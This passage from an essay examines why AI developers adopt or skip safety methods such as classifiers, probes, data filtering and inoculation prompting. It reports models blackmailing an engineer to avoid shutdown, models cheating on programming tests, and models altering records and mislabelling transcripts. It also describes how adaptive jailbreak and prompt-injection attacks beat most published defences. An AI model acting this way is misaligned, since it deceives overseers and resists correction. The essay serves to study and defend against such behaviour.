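Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either achieved nothing, because others would have developed human feedback anyway, or sped up AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That is fair, but the benefit of doing it sooner depends on what researchers did with the extra time. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate to give interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than those it turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop human feedback and worked on something else in the meantime. Christiano considered this the best argument that his work had made little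 difference.

Both sides accepted that human feedback was commercially useful, but they disagreed about whether its adoption counts as a success for safety. A list of adopted methods therefore can't show how much safety research has achieved.

### Safetywashing

A company can also appear to adopt safety research by reporting good results on a safety benchmark, even if the scores rise simply because its models are becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how often this could happen. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of these scores that best separated the models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used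 each model's value on it as its capability score.

Finally, Ren and colleagues checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation measured little besides capability. They counted anything below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

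| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
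| Resisting human-written attacks | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. Scores on others got worse as models improved, including those for sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

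The choice of formula alone can make a safety measure correlate with accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, is the sum of two parts. One part measures how far the model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. The other is the average of p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that used only the first part had a correlation of 20.1%.

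Ren and colleagues blame public relations, researchers' wish to attract grants, and a habit of treating anything a safety team produces as safety research. They also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of the BBQ bias test as a safety result, although its designers had included that part only for contrast.

A property can matter for safety and also improve with capability. A model that gives fewer false medical answers is safer, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues mostly accept this objection, but argue that safety researchers should leave such properties to everyone else because ordinary progress will improve them anyway. Their findings also don't undermine every result on these benchmarks. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, and greater scale can't explain the difference because the two share the same architecture.

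A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by members of the same team, raised a more serious problem. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work, so a correlation may reflect developers' choices rather than the benchmark itself. If developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. One of the study's co-authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that will persist as models grow.

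Later work supports this caution. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited safety benchmarks for AI agents and found that one benchmark's correlation with a test of general knowledge fell from 0.85 to 0.16 when the number of models rose from nine to twenty. Ren and colleagues used more models, but all of them date from 2024 or earlier. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled as testing refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often disagreed with others under the same label, so a single correlation for "safety" would mean little.

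Safetywashing shows how companies could claim progress without adopting anything, but not how often they do. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that greater capability won't solve, but if developers mostly adopt what improves the product, they are least likely to adopt solutions to these problems. As a way out, the summary suggests looking for training methods that make safety improve along with capability, so that developers get safety improvements without having to choose them.

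### Why deploy safeguards that users dislike?

Developers also deploy safeguards that make their products worse for some paying customers. Adversarial training, now almost universal, mainly protects people other than the user. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with weapons of mass destruction, add to the cost of running a model and block some harmless questions, such as a biology student's, with no benefit to the person asking.

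Other cases fit the weaker claim. OpenAI developed a text watermarking method, which hides a signal in a model's writing so that software can recognise the text, but in 2024 the company was still withholding it from ChatGPT. A watermark does little for the person who asked for the text, and some users would rather not have one.

Delaney and colleagues list reputation and regulation alongside usefulness as reasons for companies to do safety research. A good reputation helps a company attract staff and customers, and a chatbot that insults people can quickly damage that reputation. This probably explains much of the effort to prevent offensive answers. But reputation depends on what outsiders can see, so a company could protect its own with a reassuring benchmark score. Reputation is a weaker explanation for why a company would use an expensive classifier whose accuracy the public can't check.

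Liability should lead companies to concentrate on harms that have identifiable victims and that courts already recognise, such as fraud or abuse imagery. It is a less reliable incentive to guard against biological weapons. No court has had to decide what a developer owes the victims of an attack that its model made possible, and the damages could exceed what the company could pay. Once a potential claim is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one gives it no further financial reason to be careful.

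The remaining possible explanation is that the people who run these companies fear what their models could do. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They left such values out of their analysis because it was unclear how the values would affect particular decisions, and because growing profits might weaken them. Safeguards against weapons fit this motive well, since they address a disaster that has not happened and that few customers ask about. But an attack traced to a model would also destroy its developer's reputation, so a purely selfish developer might install the same classifier.

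A company's motives for adopting safeguards would be easier to tell apart in its internal use of AI, where safeguards slow down its own staff and are invisible to customers and the press. A company that cared only about its image would cut back on safeguards there first.

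## How do compute cost, delay and false refusals keep a method out?

Even a developer that sincerely wants to prevent a weapons attack has to bear the burden of its safeguards, which often falls on staff who didn't propose them. A safety team can recommend a classifier that reads every conversation, but another team has to find the chips to run it, and somebody has to answer the chemistry teacher whose question it blocked. A single figure for the alignment tax doesn't show how that burden is divided. A method can have a small overall burden and still fail because one of these teams can't accept its share.

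### Who pays for a safeguard

| Cost | When it arises | Who in the company is likely to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Once per model | The team running the training, which has fewer chips for everything else |
| Compute per request | Every time someone uses the model | The team that runs the service, and whoever sets its prices |
| Delay before the first word | Every time someone uses the model | The product team, because users notice slow answers |
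| False refusals | On a small share of harmless requests | Support and sales staff, who deal with annoyed customers |
| Lost capability | For as long as the model is in use | The post-training team, whose work customers judge partly by test scores |
| Engineering time | While building the safeguard, and again when the model changes | Engineers who would otherwise work on something else |

Delay matters because chatbots normally stream their answers, meaning they show the text while the model is still writing it. If an answer takes 20 seconds to write, streaming lets the user start reading almost at once. A safeguard that checks only finished answers would make the user wait the full 20 seconds before seeing any text.

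Developers can often reduce one of these problems by accepting another. For example, training the main model itself to detect dangerous requests would need little extra compute per request. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explained that this was unattractive at Anthropic because it could have side effects on the model's performance, make weaknesses harder to patch, and complicate an already complex training process. A separate classifier avoids these problems, but the company then pays to run it on every request.

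### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a safeguard whose drawbacks the developer measured and then reduced. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of permitted topics, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They had a language model write examples of both kinds and trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the reply as the main model wrote it. The second classifier updated its estimate of harm after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stopped the reply if the estimate rose too high.

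The team wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Paid attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding one. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a product anyone could sell. Any classifier can stop more attacks if its designers let it block more harmless requests, so a figure for blocked attacks means little without the false refusal rate.

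Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless requests. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to less than 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

Both figures are approximate. The refusal figure is based on about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The compute figure comes from Anthropic's list prices, which include a profit margin, so the true overhead may differ. Most of the calculated compute cost came from the classifier that read the input. An average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so that classifier processed 97% of the text.

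The increase in refusals also varied by subject. The classifiers refused an extra 3.4% of conversations about chemistry, about nine times the overall rate of 0.38%. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. A drug company choosing between AI models would care much more about the 26% than about the overall rate.

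Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers worked better when they treated the task as predicting the next word of a verdict. But for the classifier that read replies, they chose a less accurate design because it was easier to combine with streaming.

A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), says that the compute and the refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the system. These problems didn't keep the method out altogether, since the same paper reports refusal rates on production traffic for a rebuilt version of the first system. But they gave Anthropic a reason to look for a method that needed less compute and caused fewer refusals.

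### How Anthropic cut the compute

The table shows the results after each of the three changes that led to the new system, with compute relative to the rebuilt first version. A serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
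|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with activation probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The old output classifier checked replies without the request, so attackers could have the model disguise a dangerous reply to look innocent on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. Attackers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, although with only two found, chance could explain much of the difference. Compute rose by half because a larger classifier now had to read the replies.

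The second change was a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Its cost is

cost = first stage + share escalated × second stage

The first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

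The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the cascade, but the cascade design accounts for a factor of only about 1.8. The remaining factor of three came from a newer second-stage model and better software. Someone who copied the idea from the paper without Anthropic's newer models and software would save much less compute.

The formula gives a compute cost of 0.33 even if the first-stage classifier escalates nothing, so a further saving had to come from the first stage. The third change was therefore to replace this classifier with an activation probe.

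A model produces thousands of internal numbers for every token it processes, and a linear probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Because the main model has already computed the numbers, the probe needs very little extra computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

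In an earlier experiment, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared low-compute ways to detect requests about biological weapons. Their better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% of the main model's compute. Retraining only the last layer of a copy of the main model worked better, roughly matching a classifier that used 25%. They could publish only illustrative compute figures for these methods, because the true ones would have revealed confidential details of the model's design. They tested the probes only on attacks aimed at other classifiers, so the results don't show how the probes would perform against people trying to evade them.

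The production version needed changes to suit streaming. A single odd word could push the probe's score over the limit and cut off a harmless answer, so the team averaged scores over 16 tokens during training. When a conversation started innocently and turned dangerous, ordinary training would have penalised the probe for giving the innocent part a low score, so the team gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm.

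The probe now checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. This works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. If the probe takes almost no compute, the formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

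The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. That comparison is flattering, since the exchange classifier used the most compute of any system in the table. The final system uses about 29 times less than the rebuilt first version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the remaining overhead is roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

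The design also adds little delay. The probe produces its score while the main model generates text, whereas a separate classifier is always at least one step behind. Only escalated exchanges have to wait for a second check.

These savings required a lot of engineering. Of the paper's 29 authors, 15 worked on infrastructure or monitoring. Mistakes in this work can undo the protection, as Sharma and colleagues had found when a software error let attackers read up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. University researchers can invent a better probe, but they can't install it in Claude without access to the model's internal numbers and the software that serves it.

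Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the system, which needs less compute than the exchange classifier, is not much weaker. It is poor evidence that the system is stronger, because one more discovery would have doubled its rate to about 10 serious weaknesses per million attempts, slightly worse than the exchange classifier's rate.

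Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without probes, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may still face disproportionately many refusals. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they provide no evidence about fraud or hacking.

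### Why most alarms are false

The 2025 system refused 3,800 of every million harmless conversations, and the 2026 system flagged 500 of every million requests. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop, but one conversation can contain many requests, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The rebuilt first version refused 730 requests per million, which makes the drop closer to a third. The final system also refuses more requests than the cascade without the probe, so Anthropic seems to have accepted a few more refusals in exchange for using much less compute.

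Even 500 refusals per million would greatly outnumber the real attacks if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 exchanges in every million are serious attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches 95% of them. The share of alarms that are genuine is

genuine share = attacks caught ÷ (attacks caught + false alarms)

With 9.5 genuine alarms and 3,800 false ones, about one alarm in 400 is genuine. With 500 false alarms, about one in 54 is. For half the alarms to be genuine, the classifier could make only about ten mistakes per million harmless exchanges, a fiftieth of the 2026 system's rate. The attack rate here is invented, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also assume that harmful requests are a negligible share of real traffic.

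This limits how a company can respond to an alarm. Refusing to answer is tolerable, because an innocent user can rephrase the question or go elsewhere. Closing the account after one alarm would punish dozens of innocent people for each attacker. Human review is possible but expensive. At two minutes per alarm, checking 3,800 alarms per million exchanges takes 127 hours of staff time, while checking 500 takes 17.

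A cascade reduces the harm from false alarms as well as the compute needed. The probe escalates about 55,000 exchanges per million, and the system then releases about 99% of them. If the probe had blocked everything it flagged, the system would have refused one request in 18. Because an escalation takes only a little compute, the designers could set the probe to flag exchanges readily without annoying many users.

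### What is deployed now?

Anthropic's publications leave some doubt about which version protected users. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, meaning that the system scored real traffic but its decisions didn't affect users. Their paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also states that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", and Anthropic's summary describes the month simply as deployment. But the abstract for the ICLR 2026 version calls the cascade without probes, which had a 0.036% refusal rate, "production-grade" and presents the probes as an exploration.

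The evidence that Anthropic uses classifiers of some kind is firmer. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic says it has deployed a classifier for nuclear misuse on Claude traffic, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Its August 2026 Risk Report treats the absence of bioweapon filters as a failure, which implies that they are normally in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. Neither the Risk Report nor the article establishes whether the current filters use probes.

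OpenAI has also used a cascade. Its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite, describe a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second one that uses more compute and runs only when needed. Two competitors have adopted the same way of saving compute, which suggests that the compute needed to check every conversation thoroughly was an obstacle for both.

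### Paying once by filtering the training data

A developer can avoid spending compute on every request by removing dangerous text from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models. A keyword search cleared about 92% of the documents, leaving only the rest for a small classifier to check for text related to biological weapons.

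The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the compute needed for training, and the filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. For a training run costing $300 million, 0.83% would be about $2.5 million. The share should be smaller for a larger model, because the filter processes each document once regardless of the model's size, while training a larger model takes more compute per document.

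Filtering training data can remove harmless text, much as a model can refuse harmless requests. In the final phase of training, the keyword search flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier cleared nearly half of them. O'Brien and colleagues still saw no loss in unrelated abilities, even when they filtered with the keyword search alone.

The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text covering the dangerous knowledge they lacked, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them and the developer can't make users run a classifier.

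A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through web search. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit in this when a company runs the model itself, because it could give trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a separate database of sensitive material. For an open-weight model it is a serious gap, and none of the defences they tested stopped an attacker who combined further training with supplied documents.

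Filtering training data is also less flexible, which Sharma and colleagues gave as a reason to prefer classifiers. If a developer discovers a new dangerous topic after launch, it can retrain a classifier, but it has to wait until it trains the next model to filter that topic out.

Anthropic's experiment had weaker results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reduced a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. This removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss elsewhere. The classifier that scored best in preliminary tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the entire training dataset, so they used a much smaller classifier that was almost as accurate. The post does not say whether Anthropic filters the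 data for its commercial models this way.

OpenAI has been more explicit. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement, in the model card for an open-weight model, that it filtered harmful material from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The company reused existing filters, which suggests that filtering is a regular practice there, and it has hinted at similar filtering for GPT-4o.

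O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering by mid-2025, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* team, told Fortune that copyright is one reason for this secrecy, and that few academic or non-profit groups can afford to run filtering experiments. Measuring what a filter does to a model requires training at least two models from scratch, one with the filter and one without, so outsiders would struggle to show a frontier developer how filtering would affect a model as large as the ones it trains.

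## Why do methods that work in a paper fail in a production system?

Even a cheap method may go unused if it doesn't work in a production system. Researchers usually work with smaller models and tidier data than companies do. A method that did well in their tests may miss attacks in real traffic, disrupt a training process that many teams depend on, or fail when someone seriously tries to defeat it.

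### Short training prompts and long real ones

Activation probes add almost no computation to running a model, which is why Anthropic tried one in its Constitutional Classifiers. But a probe can still miss nearly everything it should catch. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for a probe to identify because an attacker and the engineer fixing the weakness may ask very similar questions.

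The team trained its probes mostly on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones, some close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A programmer who asks about an entire codebase might send a prompt that long. The simplest probe, which scores every token and averages the scores, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a probe gives harmful tokens a score of 4 and harmless tokens −1, and flags any prompt with an average above zero. A 100-token prompt with 40 harmful tokens averages

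(40 × 4 + 60 × −1) ÷ 100 = 1

so the probe flags it. If the same 40 tokens appear in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is

(40 × 4 + 9,960 × −1) ÷ 10,000 = −0.98

and the prompt gets through. A probe that uses the highest score instead of the average gets 4 both times.

Taking the maximum score creates a different problem. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores high by accident. A 100-token prompt has only a 0.1% chance of containing such a token, but a 900,000-token prompt will contain about nine, so the probe will flag almost every prompt that long. One of the team's probes that used the maximum flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

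Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. With equal weights, a single score of 4 next to nine scores of −1 averages −0.5, which is too low to trigger the probe, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 4 still average 4.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
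|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The probe in the second row learns which tokens to weight most. It did very well on public datasets, where the training and test prompts came from the same source. Researchers who had only those datasets could reasonably have recommended it, but it would have missed 88% of the long attacks.

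Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, partly because the internal numbers for long prompts don't fit in the chips' memory. The selected design did nearly as well without that training, with an overall error of 2.64% compared with 2.38% for the probe trained on long prompts. This measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

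Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt itself, had an overall error of 2.04% but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run as a probe. It beat every probe in Kramár and colleagues' main results, although they claim elsewhere in the paper that one probe outperformed all the language models. They then combined a probe with Flash in a cascade that accepts the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high and sends the other prompts to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so the safer conclusion is that the cascade roughly matches Flash at a small fraction of the cost.

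Disguised attacks remained a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests to look innocent, with a single attempt per request, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. A more elaborate method that learned from its failures did not do significantly better, but skilled people might. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence.

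Google still deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings "informed the successful deployment". This is good evidence of adoption, although they don't specify which design Google chose or how many attacks it catches in practice.

### Changing the model instead of adding a part

Unlike a probe, circuit breakers and machine unlearning change the main model. Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, retrain it so that the internal states leading to a harmful answer no longer produce one. Both methods appeal to developers because a safeguard inside the model needs no extra computation for each request. But developers are likely to find them harder to adopt than a separate classifier.

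One reason is that changing a model's weights can have side effects. Knowledge of how a virus spreads helps a nurse as well as a terrorist, and the same weights may store both uses of it. A change to the weights can even make the model worse at arithmetic, so the developer has to repeat its tests of everything the model does. A separate classifier doesn't carry this risk, though a faulty one can block a good answer.

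A safeguard in the main model's weights also takes longer to repair than a classifier, which can be replaced separately. The company has to retrain the model, test it again and release a new version to customers whose software may rely on how the old one behaved.

The third difficulty is that post-training has many rounds that all alter the same weights. A later round that teaches programming might restore knowledge that an earlier one suppressed, so the company would have to do the unlearning last or keep repeating it. Other teams would also have to consider the unlearning as a possible cause whenever their test scores fell. Anthropic gave similar reasons for not training its main model to detect dangerous requests.

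These are arguments about what developers are likely to do, and there is little public evidence of how much each one matters inside a company. But a related experiment shows that removing a behaviour from a model's weights can make the model worse at its task. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) compared ways of training on flawed data without picking up its faults. In one test, the data contained programs that cheated by writing the expected test results directly into the code. One method confined the cheating to a set of extra weights and then deleted them. With Google's Gemma model, this reduced cheating on request to 2%, compared with 80% for a method that deleted nothing, but only 32% of its programs were correct, compared with 67%. With another model, OLMo, the difference in correct programs was smaller, at 50% and 60%.

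Anthropic has studied a more flexible way to remove knowledge, called modular pretraining. It keeps knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses in separate parts of the model, which the developer can switch on or off. This could make it easier to give vetted biologists more access than the public. But the developer has to build it in during pretraining, when a mistake is most expensive.

Almost every leading developer uses adversarial training. Circuit breakers and unlearning are probably harder to adopt because they add a separate procedure that somebody has to maintain, while adversarial training gives an existing process more examples to learn from. Changing the weights can't be the whole obstacle, because adversarial training changes them too, and so does every round of post-training.

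### Twelve defences against determined attackers

Many published defences are also much weaker than their inventors believed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material the AI reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user.

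Most of the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But their tests typically used a fixed list of known attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks and plenty of computing power, and for most of the defences more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Results of adaptive attacks |
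|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | More than 95% succeeded against each |
| Training the model on attacks | 3 | 96% succeeded against one, and all against the other two |
| Separate filters | 4 | More than 90% succeeded against three, and 71% against the fourth |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% succeeded against one, and all against the other |

Both trained defences, circuit breakers and MetaSecAlign, failed every time, although MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of the attacks in a fixed test set. A defence can learn to recognise the attacks on a public list without learning to stop new ones, so a low attack success rate on that list is weak evidence that the defence will stop a determined attacker.

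Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively defeated the defence every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. A research group that relies on automated attacks may therefore overestimate its defence, even if it tests carefully.

The high success rates don't mean that an ordinary user could break a production system as easily. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources so that the results would reflect the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the attacker. The automated attack on the filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A company doesn't have to show users that score, and it can suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious requests. The retest also mostly examined each defence on its own, whereas a production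 system can use several at once.

Weakness against adaptive attacks can't fully explain which defences developers choose, either. Frontier developers use filters, even though filters did almost as badly as circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues call filters limited but useful, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attackers. Circuit breakers are harder to justify because they require retraining the main model and are no stronger.

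Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the retest, so people at the companies that would have to adopt these defences knew its conclusions. Kramár and colleagues cite it to explain why Google has to monitor for harmful requests as well as train Gemini to refuse them.

There is less evidence about whether results hold for larger models, since outsiders can rarely repeat an experiment on a frontier model. Anthropic's own earlier experiments, on models no more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, suggested that small changes to its training process do not readily produce a model with subtle or consistent harmful goals. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that it had much less confidence in applying this finding to the new model, because that model was so much more capable.

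Results can differ even between models of similar size. Africa and Holmes tested their training method on three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. On two, it preserved the useful behaviour in the training data about as well as an older method did, but on the third, part of that behaviour was lost.

### Inoculation prompting

Some safety research fits into production easily. Developers often have to train on tasks with flawed scoring, and a model that earns rewards by cheating on programming tests may learn to cheat elsewhere. Finding and fixing every flaw in the tests takes a lot of work, so *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompts instead. During training, each prompt explicitly asks the model to cheat, for example by writing code that works only for the given tests. After training, the model cheats much less when users give it ordinary prompts.

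Wichers and colleagues suggest that if a model already cheats when asked, training it on examples of requested cheating puts little pressure on it to change. Without the request in the prompt, the same examples would teach it to cheat by default. In their experiments, prompts that drew more cheating from the model before training tended to protect it better against learning the behaviour. In four settings, adding such requests to the training prompts reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the skill they wanted to teach.

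A separate paper by Tan and colleagues, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the added prompt works well only if it describes the unwanted trait. Both teams tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, but much of the cheating that worries developers arises in reinforcement learning. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic researchers then tried the method in production reinforcement learning.

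Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting quickly. Wichers and colleagues published their work on the method in October 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported that it had used it "in our highest-risk settings" when training Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, Anthropic listed it as a backup measure for Mythos Preview. The method needs no new component and no extra computation when people use the model, and engineers can drop it from the next training run by deleting a sentence.

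Inoculation prompting has side effects. When Anthropic tested its monitor for detecting cheating during training, the monitor missed one kind because the inoculation prompt had described it as permitted. Wichers and colleagues found that the method sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful instructions, and that longer training could weaken its effect.

The unwanted behaviour can also return if a user's instructions resemble the training prompt. In the tests that allowed a comparison, Africa and Holmes found that such instructions produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time with one version of the method. When they replaced the English prompt with an invented token that users can't type, the rate fell to 8% or less. But their version failed for sycophancy and harassment, and a developer has to create the token before training and remove it afterwards. Given these weaknesses,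 Anthropic's decision to use inoculation as a backup for Mythos Preview, alongside checks of the training tasks and monitoring, looks sensible.

### From blackmail tests to new training data

A finding can be harder to use than a method, because it may reveal a fault without suggesting how to fix it. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described fictional scenarios in which models could achieve their goals only by doing harm. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later said its fixes took several months to develop.

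*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the fault largely to a mismatch between the training data and the blackmail scenarios, much like the one that made the early Gemini probes fail. Anthropic had trained Claude 4 against harmful behaviour almost entirely on conversations. The scenarios had the model act as an agent with tools such as email, and training that had been good enough for a chatbot did not carry over to them.

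Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios similar to the tests reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With roughly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

A dataset that looked nothing like the tests did equally well with 1/28 as much text. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, and without that step the rate was 19%.

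Training on something close to the test also makes the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations unlike the training examples, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer that looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

An even smaller change also substantially reduced misaligned behaviour. The team added descriptions of tools to existing training conversations, even though the tools were of no use for the task.

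These experiments compare one dataset with another, so they are fairly good evidence about what works on Sonnet 4. They are weaker evidence about why later Claude models behave better, because Anthropic improved many other parts of its training at the same time. The later models have also improved on only some kinds of misbehaviour. In a follow-up study, Anthropic found frontier models from several developers altering records, hiding changes to code and mislabelling transcripts in simulated workplaces.

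Inoculation prompting and the advice dataset fitted easily into Anthropic's training because they supplied new text to steps it already ran. But the people who developed these methods worked for Anthropic or took part in its research programmes, which may have helped as much as the methods' design.

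## Why is certified robustness absent from deployed language models?

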